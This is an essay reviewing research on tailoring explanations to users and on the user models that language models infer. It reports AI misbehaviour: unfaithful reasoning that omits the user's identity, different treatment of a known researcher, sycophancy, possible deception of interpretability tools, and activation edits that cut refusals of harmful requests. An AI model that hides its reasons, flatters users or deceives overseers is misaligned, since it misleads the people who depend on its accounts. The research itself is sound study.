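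Researchers recruited 123 people online, asked each to rate six pairs of explanations, and kept the answers of 111. Each pair gave a shorter and a longer explanation of the same conclusion. People generally preferred the longer one, but the complete trace scored no better than the version without trivial logic, and many people called it repetitive. They also saw no point in stating, in an explanation of a heatwave, that 35 degrees is more than 25.

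Most people valued the connecting rules, because without them an explanation read like a list of unrelated facts. Five experts with a defence background had similar preferences. One appreciated the definition of "illegal fishing activities", because the technical term can cover activities that involve no fish. The experts did not need the background knowledge, but some of the public found it helpful. One participant understood a prediction of thunderstorm asthma only after reading about the humidity.

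So a single version that kept the rules and left out the trivial steps would have satisfied most people in both groups, and only the background knowledge needed adjusting. But five experts are too few for a firm comparison. Blom and colleagues also measured only satisfaction, and they note that they did not test whether the explanations helped anyone make a decision. Showing the two versions together may also have made the shorter one look incomplete.

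Preferences can differ more sharply between roles. Bahel and colleagues describe Kim and colleagues' study of a simulated system for managing a speech impairment. Patients preferred the less detailed of two explanations, and clinicians the more detailed one. A hospital could meet both preferences with two fixed versions, without modelling any individual.

### Which differences between people have mattered

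A user's knowledge of AI has been a less dependable guide to tailoring explanations than one might expect. In *The Who in XAI*, Upol Ehsan and colleagues compared how people with and without a background in AI perceived several types of explanation. Both groups trusted numerical explanations more than they should have, though for different reasons. An explanation written for specialists could therefore mislead them too, and neither group's preferences would have been a good basis for tailoring explanations in this study.

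Robert Nimmo and colleagues examined whether personalisation was worth pursuing, in a 2024 paper whose subtitle calls it a possible "rabbit hole". They had 149 people use a system that flagged inappropriate comments and explained its decisions, then tested whether the results varied with a range of user characteristics. Very few characteristics mattered, and only age and openness to experience were related to how well people actually understood the system. The study covered one system with a fairly simple task, so it does not rule out larger effects in medicine or lending, but it makes collecting personality scores to improve explanations harder to justify.

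Bahel and colleagues describe a study of music recommendations in which less open people preferred explanations with graphs. This does not confirm Nimmo's finding about openness, which concerned understanding rather than preference. Most findings about personality also lack confirmation, since they come from single systems and seldom recur in the next study.

The evidence is strongest for tailoring explanations to people's knowledge of the subject. That knowledge affected how much people learned in the research on expertise reversal, who benefited from explanations in the decision game, and what accountants chose to read. There is less evidence for tailoring to goals and preferences, but it is encouraging. Besides Carenini and Moore's results with house-buyers, an experiment by Hostetter and colleagues found that students learned more when a tutoring program gave different one-sentence explanations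 of its suggestions to those who wanted to learn and those who wanted to finish quickly.

Tailored explanations have not reliably done better than a well-written general text. Tailoring had no benefit in the smoking trial, which had the strongest general text and the strictest measure. It did better when compared with an argument written for a buyer who cared equally about everything, and with explanations that students had to click a button to see and some never saw. The experiments on machine-learning systems leave the question open, because none compared a tailored explanation with a carefully written general one and then checked whether people made better decisions.

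## Language models that infer who is asking, 2023–2026

Paris had to give TAILOR two writing strategies and a list of what each user knew. A large language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, can explain damp to a surveyor, a tenant or a ten-year-old without such preparation. It also takes follow-up questions in ordinary language, so the kind of conversation that Moore and Paris engineered for Lisp programmers is now possible on almost any subject.

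People ask chatbots to explain facts about the world and to explain the chatbots' own advice. These requests are easy to confuse, but a language model can be very good at the first and still be unable to do the second. A tenant who asks why water condenses on a cold wall can check the answer in a physics textbook. If the tenant then asks why the chatbot recommended a fan, a correct answer has to describe the computation that produced the recommendation, which the tenant can't look up anywhere.

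### User models that nobody wrote

Chatbots form something like a user model even though nobody programs one into them. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who mentions the Eiffel Tower and then asks for the exchange rate with the US dollar. The language model gives the rate for the euro. If the user mentions Shibuya Crossing, a landmark in Tokyo, the model assumes a Japanese context instead. Choi and colleagues attribute such inferences partly to training in which people rate the answers, since an answer that fits the rater tends to score better.

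Kass and Finin had in mind a user model like GUMAC's, with entries stored separately, where a programmer could read them. A language model's assumptions about the user are somewhere in its activations, the thousands of numbers it computes at each stage of processing a text. To find them, researchers often use a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results to predict, say, whether the user went to university. If the formula also works on conversations the researchers didn't use to set the weights, the activations must contain information about the user's education.

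In 2024 Yida Chen and colleagues built a dashboard from such probes. They found approximate representations of users' age, gender, education and socioeconomic status in LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open language model. The dashboard displayed these estimates during the conversation and let people change them, which changed the model's answers. People who tried it liked seeing the estimates, which helped them notice biased behaviour and made them feel more in control.

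Probes can look more accurate than they are. Many researchers plant the user's traits in the text, for example by starting a prompt with a statement about the user, and then train a probe to recover them. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, compared probes of this kind with probes trained on conversations without planted cues. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and give equal weight to every possible answer, however rare:

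| Language model | Trained and tested on planted cues | Trained on planted cues, tested on natural text | Trained and tested on natural text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.98 | 0.39 | 0.72 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.70 |

So a probe that is nearly perfect in laboratory tests may do badly on real conversations. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to the probes trained on planted cues. On the natural text, probes were scored against the language model's own answers to a multiple-choice question about the user, and only the probes in the last column had been trained to predict those answers. Also, more than half of the natural text consisted of prompts written to get around safety rules, which are not typical conversations.

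Holmov and colleagues went on to isolate a user model that they could change as well as read. They first asked the language model multiple-choice questions about each user, covering 13 traits such as income, political orientation and intent, and recorded the probability it gave to each answer. They then trained two matrices, A and B. The matrix A compresses the activations from the conversation, h, into a list of 128 numbers, v:

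v = Ah

The matrix B adds this information to the activations, s, of an identical language model that has not seen the conversation:

s′ = s + Bv

Training adjusts A and B until the second language model gives the same answers about the user as the first. The second model's only information about the user is v, so those 128 numbers must contain whatever the answers depend on.

The researchers then altered v to see whether the answers would change. In Llama-3.1-8B, this changed the targeted trait 78% of the time, compared with 21% for the same kind of change to the full activations and 13% for random changes. Setting a user's income to low instead of middle also produced cheaper travel recommendations. The changes weren't very precise, since the answers about other traits changed 37% of the time.

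The average of all the lists describes the user these language models assume without other evidence. He is a middle-income European man with no political views, strong emotions or bad intentions, though only the lack of bad intentions was a confident guess. No designer chose this generic user model. Holmov and colleagues think it partly reflects the conversations they used.

Language models often guess wrong about their users. Choi and colleagues trained a language model to answer questions about another model's activations, and tested it on real conversations with people who had stated their gender in a survey. It identified the gender of 61% of them correctly, compared with 56% for asking the chatbot directly. It was 73% accurate at predicting which gender the chatbot would assume if asked to write the user's biography or obituary. Predicting the chatbot's assumption is more useful than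 identifying the user's gender for finding out why a chatbot gave somebody a particular answer.

### Whether the explanations fit their readers

A good guess about the reader helps only if the language model can write for that reader. Joshi, He and colleagues (2025) tested this in *ELI-Why* with questions such as why leaves change colour in the fall. A 2023 version of GPT-4 wrote three explanations for each of 400 questions, one each for adults whose education ended with elementary school, high school or graduate school. Raters then judged which level each explanation was meant for, without being told. The majority choice matched the intended level for about half of the explanations, compared with the third expected from guessing.

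For 40 of the questions, the researchers also collected explanations from the web, and raters placed 79% of these correctly. That is a big difference, but it may be partly due to the sources. The graduate explanations came from research papers and the elementary ones from an internet forum called Explain Like I'm Five. Raters can easily recognise a passage from a research paper as advanced, whether or not a graduate would learn anything from it.

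GPT-4's explanations averaged 4.6 sentences at the elementary level and 8.5 at the graduate level, and the share of words outside the 2,000 most common rose from 43% to 55%. But standard readability formulas put most of the explanations for all three levels between high school and college, and raters also chose high school most often.

In a further experiment, readers reported on their own learning. An explanation counted as informative if it introduced a concept new to them and connected it to something they already knew. The researchers used only GPT-4 explanations that raters had placed at the intended level, which should have been its better ones, but explanations from the web were still informative about 20% more often. Physics graduates fared worst, receiving an explanation that was both informative and at graduate level for only 19% of the questions.

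However, a degree is a crude guide to what somebody knows. The high-school version may be best for a physicist who wonders why countries have flags, but it would count as a failure in the 19% figure. The study therefore shows that GPT-4 was poor at writing for stereotypical readers, but it is weaker evidence of how well GPT-4 could write for a particular person.

Newer language models still have trouble adjusting their answers to small differences in expertise. Panigrahi and August (2026), in *Explain Like I'm 5 or Whatever I Choose*, had several models answer 98 scientific questions at five levels, from college student to senior researcher. Each answer was supposed to contain more jargon than the answer for the level below. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did best, with jargon rising at every step for 46% of the questions and the amount of information rising at every step for 33%.

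Those figures are better than they sound, because the language model had to get four steps right in a row. If each step had been a coin toss, it would have succeeded on about 6% of the questions. It is also unclear how an answer for a postdoctoral researcher should differ from one for a senior researcher, but Panigrahi and August got similar results with levels ranging from child to expert. They tested language models from 2025, and the developers have since released stronger ones.

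How well an explanation appears to fit its audience can depend on who judges it. In *Who Are You Explaining To?*, three language-model judges matched every explanation of a medical prediction to its intended audience. People did much worse with explanations of plans in *Mind the Prompt* (2026). For plans in the construction industry, they recognised 55% of the explanations written for experts in the field, 44% of those for AI experts and 37% of those for non-experts. The two results aren't directly comparable because the texts were different. Still, a language model might recognise an audience from conventions of style that human readers don't notice or care about, so a perfect score from such judges is weak evidence that patients will understand the explanations.

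In all these tests, the researchers told the language model who the reader was. People using a chatbot usually need it to infer what they know from the conversation and write at the right level, and these tests don't show whether it can.

### Language models that teach people about themselves

Tests of audience fit concern how well language models explain a subject. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argue that models should also use what they infer about people to explain themselves. Interpretability researchers usually inspect a network from outside and produce the same explanation for everyone, such as an image with the important pixels highlighted. In agentic interpretability, the language model helps the person understand how it works. It takes the initiative in a conversation over several turns, and forms a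 user model that it uses to shape its explanations.

Kim and colleagues' case for a user model is close to the 1988 one. Without information about the user, the language model would have to guess what to explain, and could succeed only by luck or by writing a great deal. A user who didn't know string theory and only wanted to be able to chat about it would have to keep reminding the model of this. As in 1988, the argument supports remembering what people say, but it doesn't support keeping an organised record of what they understand. Kim and colleagues count remembering an earlier remark as an implicit user model, so an ordinary chatbot already meets their minimum requirement.

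The proposal is most interesting where the language model has knowledge that people lack. In earlier work, researchers extracted chess concepts from AlphaZero, a program that plays far better than any human, and taught them to grandmasters. Kim and colleagues imagine a version that could converse. It might infer that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with complex positions, then set puzzles slightly beyond what the player could solve alone. Their examples are hypothetical, and the paper reports no experiments.

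They do propose a sensible test of whether the person can predict what the language model will do, similar to the one in the Bayesian teaching experiments. For example, someone who learns from a conversation that the model gives high marks to flowery writing should be able to predict its marks for answers they haven't seen.

Such a test is hard to run properly because the person's replies shape the explanation. No two people receive the same one, and researchers can't easily repeat a conversation or change one thing at a time. Kim and colleagues suggest using language models in place of people during development. That would be cheap, but a language model playing a confused tenant may not show the same kind of confusion as a real one.

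Kim and colleagues acknowledge that conversation is a poor way to get a complete account of a mechanism. Language models often can't explain why they behave as they do, much as people speak their native language fluently without being able to state its grammar. Agentic interpretability may also be the wrong tool if a model is deliberately and successfully deceptive. For high-stakes uses, such as checking for hidden goals, they consider inspection from outside more suitable.

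They suggest that researchers could make deception harder by altering parts of the network while questioning the model, as neurosurgeons talk to patients during brain surgery, and comparing its account with the actual changes. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence it didn't control. This could catch some lies, but only if the researchers already understood the altered part well enough to know what a truthful answer would be.

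A user model that helps a cooperative language model teach its user would also help an untrustworthy one deceive them. *Language Models Model Us* points out that anyone who wants to keep up a deception needs a good idea of what the listener believes, because a claim the listener finds unbelievable destroys trust.

### What a language model leaves out of its own account

A language model can give a false account of itself without being deceptive. MYCIN's explanation facility looked up the rules the program had used. When a tenant asks a chatbot why it recommended a fan, the chatbot generates new text the same way it generated the recommendation, and nothing guarantees that this text describes how it produced the recommendation.

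Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text resembles an expert system's trace. In one of the best-known tests of whether the text records how the model reached its answer, Turpin and colleagues placed a hint in the prompt. The hint changed the models' answers, but their written reasoning didn't mention it.

Who is asking can have the same hidden effect. In *user awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues presented Claude with 280 users through Claude Code, a programming assistant that includes the user's email address in the language model's input. The users were well-known people in AI, unknown people at the same organisations, celebrities from other fields, and ordinary Americans. The tasks had nothing to do with who was asking. In one, Claude chose what to do in an ethical dilemma, such as whether to give a food voucher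 to a starving person who wasn't on the list, and then stated how confident it was that it would actually act that way.

Claude's stated confidence was on average 1.4 percentage points lower with well-known AI figures than with ordinary users. It was 5 points lower with the researcher who leads the training of Claude's character, and Claude was also 7.3 points less likely to treat her borderline requests as suspicious. A program that checked 14,066 trials found that Claude's reasoning mentioned the user's identity in only 118 of them, or 0.84%.

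The pattern also appeared in models other than Claude. Zhong and colleagues compared how 24 language models from several companies responded to the same researcher and to ordinary users. Of these, 22 reported lower confidence with the researcher, although the difference was statistically reliable in only 16. Older models often mentioned the user in their reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5 did so 30% of the time, compared with less than 3% for the latest GPT and Claude models. Gemini 3.5 Flash was an exception at 63%.

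This is good evidence that written reasoning can omit something that affected the answer, but not that such omissions are usually important. Most of the effects were small, and a person might also fail to mention something that had shifted their confidence by one point. Zhong and colleagues could read only summaries of the reasoning in their main experiment, and a summary may leave out a passing remark.

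In the same study, Claude referred to the user in as many as a quarter of its responses when the prompt said outright that the user tested AI systems for misaligned behaviour. Turning off the written reasoning considerably weakened the effect of this information, but made little difference to the effect of recognising a famous researcher. Written reasoning may therefore be a fair guide to how a language model uses what people tell it, but a poor guide to how it uses what it infers. If that holds more generally, users are least likely to see the inferences that make up an implicit user model.

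Explanations can also come from a language model's activations instead of its own account. In *Predictive Concept Decoders*, Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025) train an assistant to predict a language model's behaviour from its activations, so the assistant's answers can be checked against that behaviour and not judged only on plausibility. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use one language model to describe an activation in words and another to reconstruct the activation from that description. Training rewards descriptions that allow a close reconstruction, which encourages the first model to include what the activation contains.

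The researchers used this to investigate a fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, which sometimes replied in Russian or another language to a message entirely in English. The descriptions suggested that the model had wrongly inferred that the user's first language was Russian, in effect a wrong entry in a user model. This led the researchers to the cause, which was training data in which somebody had translated the prompts into English but left the replies in the original language.

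These descriptions aren't fully reliable either. They can include invented details, such as a king's name when the text mentions only his dynasty. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues put more trust in general themes and recurring claims. They also write for specialists, so a tenant would need a person or a chatbot to explain the result in plain language.

Splitting the work between two methods seems to be the most promising way to make explanations both faithful and suited to the listener. One would establish the reasons without knowing who was asking, and a language model would then choose among them and word them for that person. The wheelchair robot built by Besch and colleagues worked roughly this way, since its explanations came from its own records. Those records showed explicitly what each action required, whereas a model's activations must first be interpreted, and a clear explanation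 of a mistaken interpretation would still be wrong.

### Agreeing with the user

Kass and Finin advised systems to argue from what the user already believes, and a language model can do this without being designed to. Choi and colleagues list sycophancy among the dangers of implicit user models. A language model that infers a user's opinions may agree with them instead of answering accurately. It may also infer that a user is paranoid and reinforce their fears. Training on people's ratings makes this more likely, because an answer can earn a high rating by exploiting gaps in the rater's knowledge as well as by being right.

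For example, if the tenant has complained about stale air, a chatbot might give that as its reason for recommending a fan, even if the complaint played no part in the recommendation.

Tailoring doesn't necessarily make people much easier to persuade. Carenini and Moore described the advantage of their tailored arguments for houses as marginal, and the tailored smoking letters did no better than the standard one. Even if its average effect on persuasion is small, tailoring could still do harm by making errors harder to notice. When an explanation fits people badly, they may notice that something is wrong with it, but a chatbot that knows what a tenant will accept can avoid the implausible remark that would have made the tenant check. A study that measured only changes of opinion would miss the resulting uncaught errors.

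The test that Kim and colleagues propose could detect it. A tenant who accepts the story about stale air would expect the chatbot to recommend a fan for a stuffy room with dry walls, and would find that it does not.

As a rule of thumb, Choi and colleagues also suggest that tailoring is acceptable rather than manipulative if a fully informed user would endorse it. Most people would endorse seeing prices in their own currency, but few would endorse being flattered. The rule works less well for safety measures, because somebody planning a crime would not endorse a refusal based on their intentions, even though the refusal would be right. Holmov and colleagues found that the user's apparent intentions do affect refusals by Llama-3.1-8B. The model refused 98% of a set of harmful requests, but only 62% after they altered its activations to make the user seem well-intentioned. Changing the user's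 apparent gender had no more effect than random changes.

### Privacy and stereotypes

If a language model's inference about a user's intentions affects whether it answers, an innocent person whose intentions it infers wrongly may get less help and never learn why. GRUNDY's stereotypes were written down, so a librarian could have read them and objected. But nobody wrote the language model's assumption that a user was really a Russian speaker, and a research team had to find it.

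People may also object when the guesses are correct. *Language Models Model Us* argues that many would prefer that a chatbot not routinely infer their gender, ethnicity or personal beliefs, whatever it does with that information. GRUNDY's users described themselves, so they could decide what to leave out. Someone who asks a chatbot about damp doesn't have that choice, because the clues are in how they write.

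One response is to show users what a model has guessed about them, as Chen and colleagues did, so that they can correct mistakes. Choi and colleagues suggest that similar tools could stop a model from tailoring its answers to traits a user hasn't chosen to disclose. But other people could use such tools to learn about users for their own benefit. Holmov and colleagues warn that their tool could help to profile people, and say that nobody should use it to make decisions about individuals.

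Another reply is to limit the language model to what people have said about themselves. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models over time, the researchers gave the language model either summaries of earlier conversations or descriptions based on a survey, and told it not to speculate beyond them. This precaution is reasonable, but it controls only what the language model writes. Holmov and colleagues point out that a judgement about the user can keep affecting the answers after the language model stops stating it, and is then harder to find.

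There is also little reason to collect such facts for most explanations. A chatbot's explanation of condensation should depend on whether the tenant has heard of the dew point, and income and gender are poor guides to that. The chatbot could ask, or it could let the tenant choose how complex the answer should be. Panigrahi and August gave 16 people a slider that made each answer simpler or more complex, and 13 liked the flexibility. With an ordinary chatbot, seven had typed out the level they wanted, and one complained that it had misjudged their understanding. The slider needed no user model, although ten people wanted the levels to differ more.
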